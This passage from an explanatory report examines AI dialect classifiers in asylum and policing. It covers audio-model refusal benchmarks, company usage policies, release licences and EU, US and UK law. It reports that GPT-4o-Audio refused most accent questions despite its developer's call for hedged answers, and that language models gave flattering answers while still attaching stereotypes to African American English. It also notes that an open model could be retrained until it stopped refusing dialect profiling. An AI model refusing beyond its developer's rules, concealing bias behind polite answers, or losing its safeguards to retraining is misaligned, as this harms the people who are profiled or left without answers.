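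OpenAI reports that the model followed these rules in 84 percent of test cases, up from 60 percent for an early version. That figure combines both kinds of guesses, so it doesn't show how well the model handled accent.

### How often audio models refuse

In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether audio models would reveal personal traits from a voice. They collected 22,064 clips, mainly from public lectures by people whose backgrounds were on record, and asked 13 models about eight traits, including age, income, health and accent. The table gives some of the accent results, in percent.

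| Model | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.05 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.81 | 16.03 |
| StepAudio2 | 39.55 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 28.35 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 6.49 | 54.35 |
| Average of nine open models | 25.90 | 0.12 |

The "correct" column counts refusals as failures. GPT-4o-Audio was right on about 14 percent of the questions it answered, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 47 percent of those it answered. GPT-4o-Audio refused more than half of the accent questions, although OpenAI's report calls for a hedged answer. OpenAI may have changed the training later, or the benchmark's wording may have triggered refusals.

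The clips are mostly in English, so the results don't show whether these models could distinguish Syrian from Iraqi Arabic. All the models in the table also have successors, and no newer public test of accent refusals appears to exist. The successors are probably more accurate, because newer models generally reason better, and asking Qwen3-Omni-Flash to reason step by step raised its accuracy on accent by 22.1 percentage points, to about four and a half times its earlier level. Refusal rates could have risen or fallen, because they depend on what each developer chose to train its models to refuse.

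Wang and colleagues also tried instructing the models not to infer personal attributes. Across six models, this raised the average refusal rate for income from 28 to almost 100 percent, but for accent only from 0.13 to 14.48 percent. Two models accounted for most of the increase for accent, and two others refused accent questions slightly less often than before. The instruction probably worked better for income because the models' training included many examples that treat income as private and few that treat accent that way.

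A police force that runs an open model also writes its instructions, so it could leave out any instruction against profiling people by dialect, or retrain the model until it stopped refusing.

Refusals also only stop a model from naming the accent. The language models that Hofmann and colleagues tested gave flattering answers about African Americans but still attached harsh stereotypes to text in African American English (AAE). An audio model could likewise refuse to name a candidate's accent but still score their interview lower because of it.

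### Keeping the accent from the model

Developers could instead withhold the audio from the model. *The Model Hears You* (2025) argues for applying the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that a program should get only the access its task requires. A bank's telephone assistant needs a caller's words but rarely their pronunciation, so the bank could transcribe the call with a separate program and give the assistant only the text.

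The HearSay results support this. When Wang and colleagues gave the models transcripts instead of audio, even the best accuracy fell below chance for most traits. But people giving public lectures tend to use standard grammar. A transcript of casual AAE would keep the habitual "be" and other features that a text classifier can detect. Transcription also disadvantages dialect speakers, because recognisers get more of their words wrong.

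### What the companies forbid

AI companies also set rules for their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, forbid classifying individuals by their biometric data, including to infer "sensitive attributes". The policy doesn't define that term, but OpenAI's 2024 report used a similar term for accent and nationality. Police need OpenAI's approval to use its services, and customers may not automate high-stakes migration decisions without human review.

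Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using its models in biometric systems that infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation, but this list doesn't include ethnic origin or nationality. Separate rules ban discrimination by national origin and using the models to make or suggest police decisions, including whom to investigate. These rules would prohibit a tool like the one planned in Maharashtra. However, an asylum office may use the models to help determine an applicant's status if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the applicant learns that AI was involved.

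Both companies can make exceptions for selected government customers. Their rules are most useful where the company can monitor customers' use and cut them off, but have no effect on an open model running on an interior ministry's own computers.

### What release limits can achieve

Makers of dialect classifiers have mostly relied on ethics statements. Elleuch et al. and Abdullah et al. published their Arabic models. Fernandes and Choudhary warned against using their work to profile people, as did Mekky et al. Wang et al. released HearSay for research only, but acknowledged that someone could use its labelled voices to train a profiling model. A user who ignores an ethics statement usually faces no penalty.

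A licence can make limits on use legally binding. In 2022 the research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM under a licence that forbids, among other things, generating information for use in law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. The maker of a dialect classifier could adopt similar terms. They would probably deter companies that sell to governments, because those companies have lawyers and could lose from a lawsuit. They would do less to deter a foreign police force, which can use the model in secret and which a university is unlikely to sue.

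Users must identify themselves or get approval before they can download a model with gated weights. Gating keeps out casual users and gives the maker a record of who downloaded the model, but any approved user can pass the file on. Meta limited its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were circulating publicly about a week later.

Restricting access to a dialect classifier protects even less if other people can build an equivalent one. Elleuch and colleagues' work with Whisper suggests that an agency can build its own from a general speech model and a small collection of labelled recordings. For dialects without public recordings, the labelled data is harder to get than the model, so restricting access to the data should achieve more than restricting the classifier's weights.

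Coarser labels reveal less about each speaker. Suppose a program gives a recording 40 percent for Syria, 25 for Jordan, 15 for Lebanon, 10 for Palestine and 10 for Iraq. An online service could add up the first four and return "Levantine, 90 percent". A translator would have what they need, and nobody would learn that Syria scored highest. But if the developer publishes the weights, users can read the score for each country before they are added. Training on regional labels from the start avoids this, but someone with a few hours of speech from each country could probably retrain the last layer to tell the countries apart.

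Documentation can help an honest buyer or a lawyer challenging a result, though it won't stop a determined profiler. It should state who the speakers were, where they grew up, how the developers recorded them, what they agreed to and which uses nobody has tested. Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das (2026), in *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)*, reviewed 203 papers on language software for social media, 24 of them on dialect detection. Only 19 of the 203 addressed privacy compliance in data collection, and only 12 gave explicit methods for anonymising the data. Even after thorough anonymisation removed the names, dialect data would still contain the slang, spelling and grammar that indicate where a writer comes from.

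A clear statement of excluded uses can also have legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, an agency that turns an ordinary program into a high-risk one takes on the duties of its provider (whoever develops a system or has it developed). The original maker normally has to give the agency documentation and technical access, but is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should convert its system to a high-risk use. Amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 keep this exception. An asylum office that repurposed a classifier covered by it would have to prove the classifier's quality without the maker's help.

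### Why asylum tools count as high-risk

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it calls high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications. The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that only perform a preparatory task or do not materially influence a decision. The IND, which leads the CELIA project, concludes that its planned tool would not qualify for these exemptions, because officers would rely on the result to decide which claims need further investigation.

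The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support that reading. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so a provider can't avoid the classification by requiring a human to make the final decision. Germany's description of DIAS as only one indication among many therefore doesn't settle whether it is high-risk. Germany would have to show that the software's task was narrow or preparatory and that it did not profile people. That would be difficult because the software's report compares a person's speech with their claimed origin.

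High-risk systems remain legal. Their providers have to manage risks, use suitable test data, keep records and tell users how accurate the system is, including for particular groups where appropriate. An applicant who is refused on the basis of such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. These duties address many of the complaints about DIAS, but outsiders would have few ways to check compliance. Providers of asylum tools assess their own systems, and the EU keeps its register entries for migration systems closed to the public.

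Most of these duties do not apply yet. The July amendments moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers biometrics and migration. Systems already in use by then have longer to comply, unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

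CELIA's tool won't be ready before 2028, so it would have to comply from its first day. DIAS, which is already in use, could run until August 2030 without complying if its design stayed much the same. The delay therefore favours DIAS, which has less published testing.

### Whether the ban on biometric categorisation covers dialect

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort people individually by race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that biometric data can come from a voice, and list a system that claims to deduce race from a voice as an example of a banned one.

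A program that labelled callers as Black because they spoke AAE would almost certainly break this rule, but one that returned only "AAE" might not, because some speakers of the dialect aren't Black. The Commission looks at a system's objective, so the answer would depend on why someone wanted the label. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* asks how the ban will apply to systems that avoid naming a sensitive trait but still enable the same outcome. A program that returns only a dialect label fits that description.

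It is less clear whether the ban covers ethnic origin. Lawmakers used only the word "race", though one could argue that this includes ethnic origin, since EU equality law usually protects "racial or ethnic origin" as a pair. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended that the law also ban biometric systems that sort people by ethnicity. The Commission classes biometric sorting as high-risk when it uses other traits protected by data protection law, including ethnic origin. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, also lists categorisation by ethnic origin as high-risk. A tool that identified Kurds by their speech would therefore probably be legal if it met the high-risk duties, unless a court read "race" to include ethnic origin.

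The banned list includes neither nationality nor regional origin, so the ban probably doesn't cover DIAS, which returns labels such as "Levantine Arabic" to help an officer assess whether someone comes from the country they claim. A European police force could also argue that a tool for spotting foreigners by accent infers nationality, not race. A court might reject that argument if the tool mainly flagged one ethnic group, but no court appears to have ruled on a dialect tool.

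The ban still allows developers to label lawfully acquired recordings by group to check that a training set represents everyone. The definition also leaves out sorting that is ancillary to a commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. This exemption could cover a speech recogniser that detects a Scottish accent to transcribe it better, but not an advertiser that wants to know who is Scottish. The ban probably doesn't cover text at all. The Commission doesn't treat emotion detection from written content as biometric, and the same reasoning would exclude a program that sorts tweets by dialect.

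### Ethnic origin in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data, whether text or speech, that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It gives similar protection to biometric data, but only when someone uses it to identify a particular person. Dialect classifiers don't identify individuals, so the rule on ethnic origin matters more for them.

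The EU's highest court interprets that rule broadly. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it held that the rule covers processing that can reveal protected information, even if the information is wrong. A "Kurmanji" label would probably qualify because most Kurmanji speakers are Kurds. "Levantine Arabic" might not, because the label covers several nationalities and ethnic groups. Nationality is again missing from the list, but it is still personal data, so an organisation needs a legal basis to process it.

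A separate directive prohibits police profiling that leads to discrimination based on ethnic origin. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it remains unclear how the GDPR and the AI Act interact where the GDPR would permit biometric processing that the AI Act bans.

The GDPR also gives people some protection against decisions made solely by a machine. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An asylum applicant could use that argument if an officer had followed the software's result with little further investigation. The applicant would first have to find out how much the officer relied on the result, which BAMF could not explain to Beck.

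Rules that protect ethnic data can also make it harder to measure which groups a classifier's errors affect. Article 4a, added by the July 2026 amendments, allows developers and users of AI to process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This makes it harder for an asylum office to argue that privacy law prevents it from comparing errors for Kurds and Arabs.

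### Accent in discrimination law

Discrimination law can apply even when a system never produces a dialect label. US federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by race or national origin, and regulators count a national group's "linguistic characteristics" as part of national origin. Manuel Fragante, who had emigrated from the Philippines, scored highest of 721 applicants on a test for a clerk's job in Honolulu. The city rejected him because interviewers found his accent hard to understand. A federal appeals court ruled for the city in 1989, but held that an employer may reject someone for an accent only if it materially interferes with the job.

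Under that standard, an employer could not defend interview software that scored applicants lower for an accent customers easily understand. But an applicant would have trouble proving that the software did this, because applicants see neither their own scores nor anyone else's. They would probably have to bring a disparate impact claim, which requires showing that the software disadvantages a whole group. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such claims low priority, although workers can still sue employers themselves.

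AAE speakers are harder to protect under American law because most were born in the country and so have to argue racial discrimination. An employer could reply that it rejected an applicant because of how they spoke, not because of their race. In 2016 an appeals court accepted a similar argument about a Black applicant who refused to cut her dreadlocks, ruling that the law protects traits people can't change but not cultural practices. Someone who grew up speaking AAE could answer that people don't choose their first dialect.

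British law defines race to include nationality and ethnic or national origins. In *Carozzi v University of Hertfordshire* (2024), a Brazilian employee complained about repeated comments on her accent. An employment tribunal rejected her harassment claim, partly because it thought the comments were about how easily colleagues could understand her. An appeal tribunal held that a comment on an accent can relate to race even if race did not motivate it. It found that the employment tribunal had applied the wrong test and sent the claim back for a new hearing.

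British law does not protect every accent. Courts recognise the Scots and the English as having different national origins, so a Scottish worker marked down for an accent may have a claim. Someone from Liverpool given the same score would probably have none, because a city is not a national origin. A classifier that separates Liverpool accents from London ones could therefore support class prejudice that the law barely restricts.

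### Whether to ban tools for establishing origin

European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, wants a ban on automated dialect recognition in asylum procedures. AlgorithmWatch reports that the group compares the technology to AI that supposedly predicts sexual orientation or political beliefs. Clara Bünger, a member of the German parliament, criticises what she calls a culture of distrust at BAMF and wants the agency to train its staff rather than buy "fallible and expensive technical solutions".

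The IND thinks that authorities should validate such tools and keep people in control of them. It agrees with the AI Act's criteria for high-risk systems and considers it essential to understand how a tool works and what its limits are before using it. It has invited outside academics to review its methods. It mainly argues that an honest applicant without papers may have little other evidence of where they grew up.

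The comparison with sexual orientation is too strong, because speech carries information about where someone grew up. The critics are right about nationality, which speech doesn't determine. That supports prohibiting a tool from reporting a nationality, but not necessarily from reporting that someone's speech resembles that of Levantine speakers.

A better argument for a ban is that supervision has not worked so far. Germany ran tens of thousands of tests before an outside evaluation, whose results were still unpublished in June 2026. The EU duties that might force a change may not apply to DIAS for almost four years. Validation also cannot help a Syrian from Daraa, because testing a tool does not enable it to separate two groups who talk alike.

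A ban on software would not stop officials from judging accents. Interpreters would still offer opinions that nobody checks, and expert analysis would still be expensive. If software makes fewer mistakes than human listeners, as Bocklet reported for DIAS, banning it could leave some truthful applicants worse off. Germany could help settle whether it does by publishing how often the software and human analysts contradict truthful applicants from each group. Some opponents would still object, however accurate the tool is, because they think a state should not use a trait against people who can't hide or change it.

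A narrower rule would address some concerns on both sides. The EU could make CELIA's recommendation binding, so that no authority could use a dialect label against an applicant without a full expert analysis. It could also require error rates for each group before a tool's first use, and require authorities to give applicants the recording and the scores. An authority that found this too expensive would have to stop using the label against applicants, which is what supporters of a ban want.

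Such a compromise is harder to justify for police screening, where a ban is the better rule. Most of the people whom officers stop are likely to be citizens or legal residents who have made no claim that their speech could support. A full expert analysis for everyone flagged would cost far more than the screening saves, and without one the police would detain people because of a label that is usually wrong.
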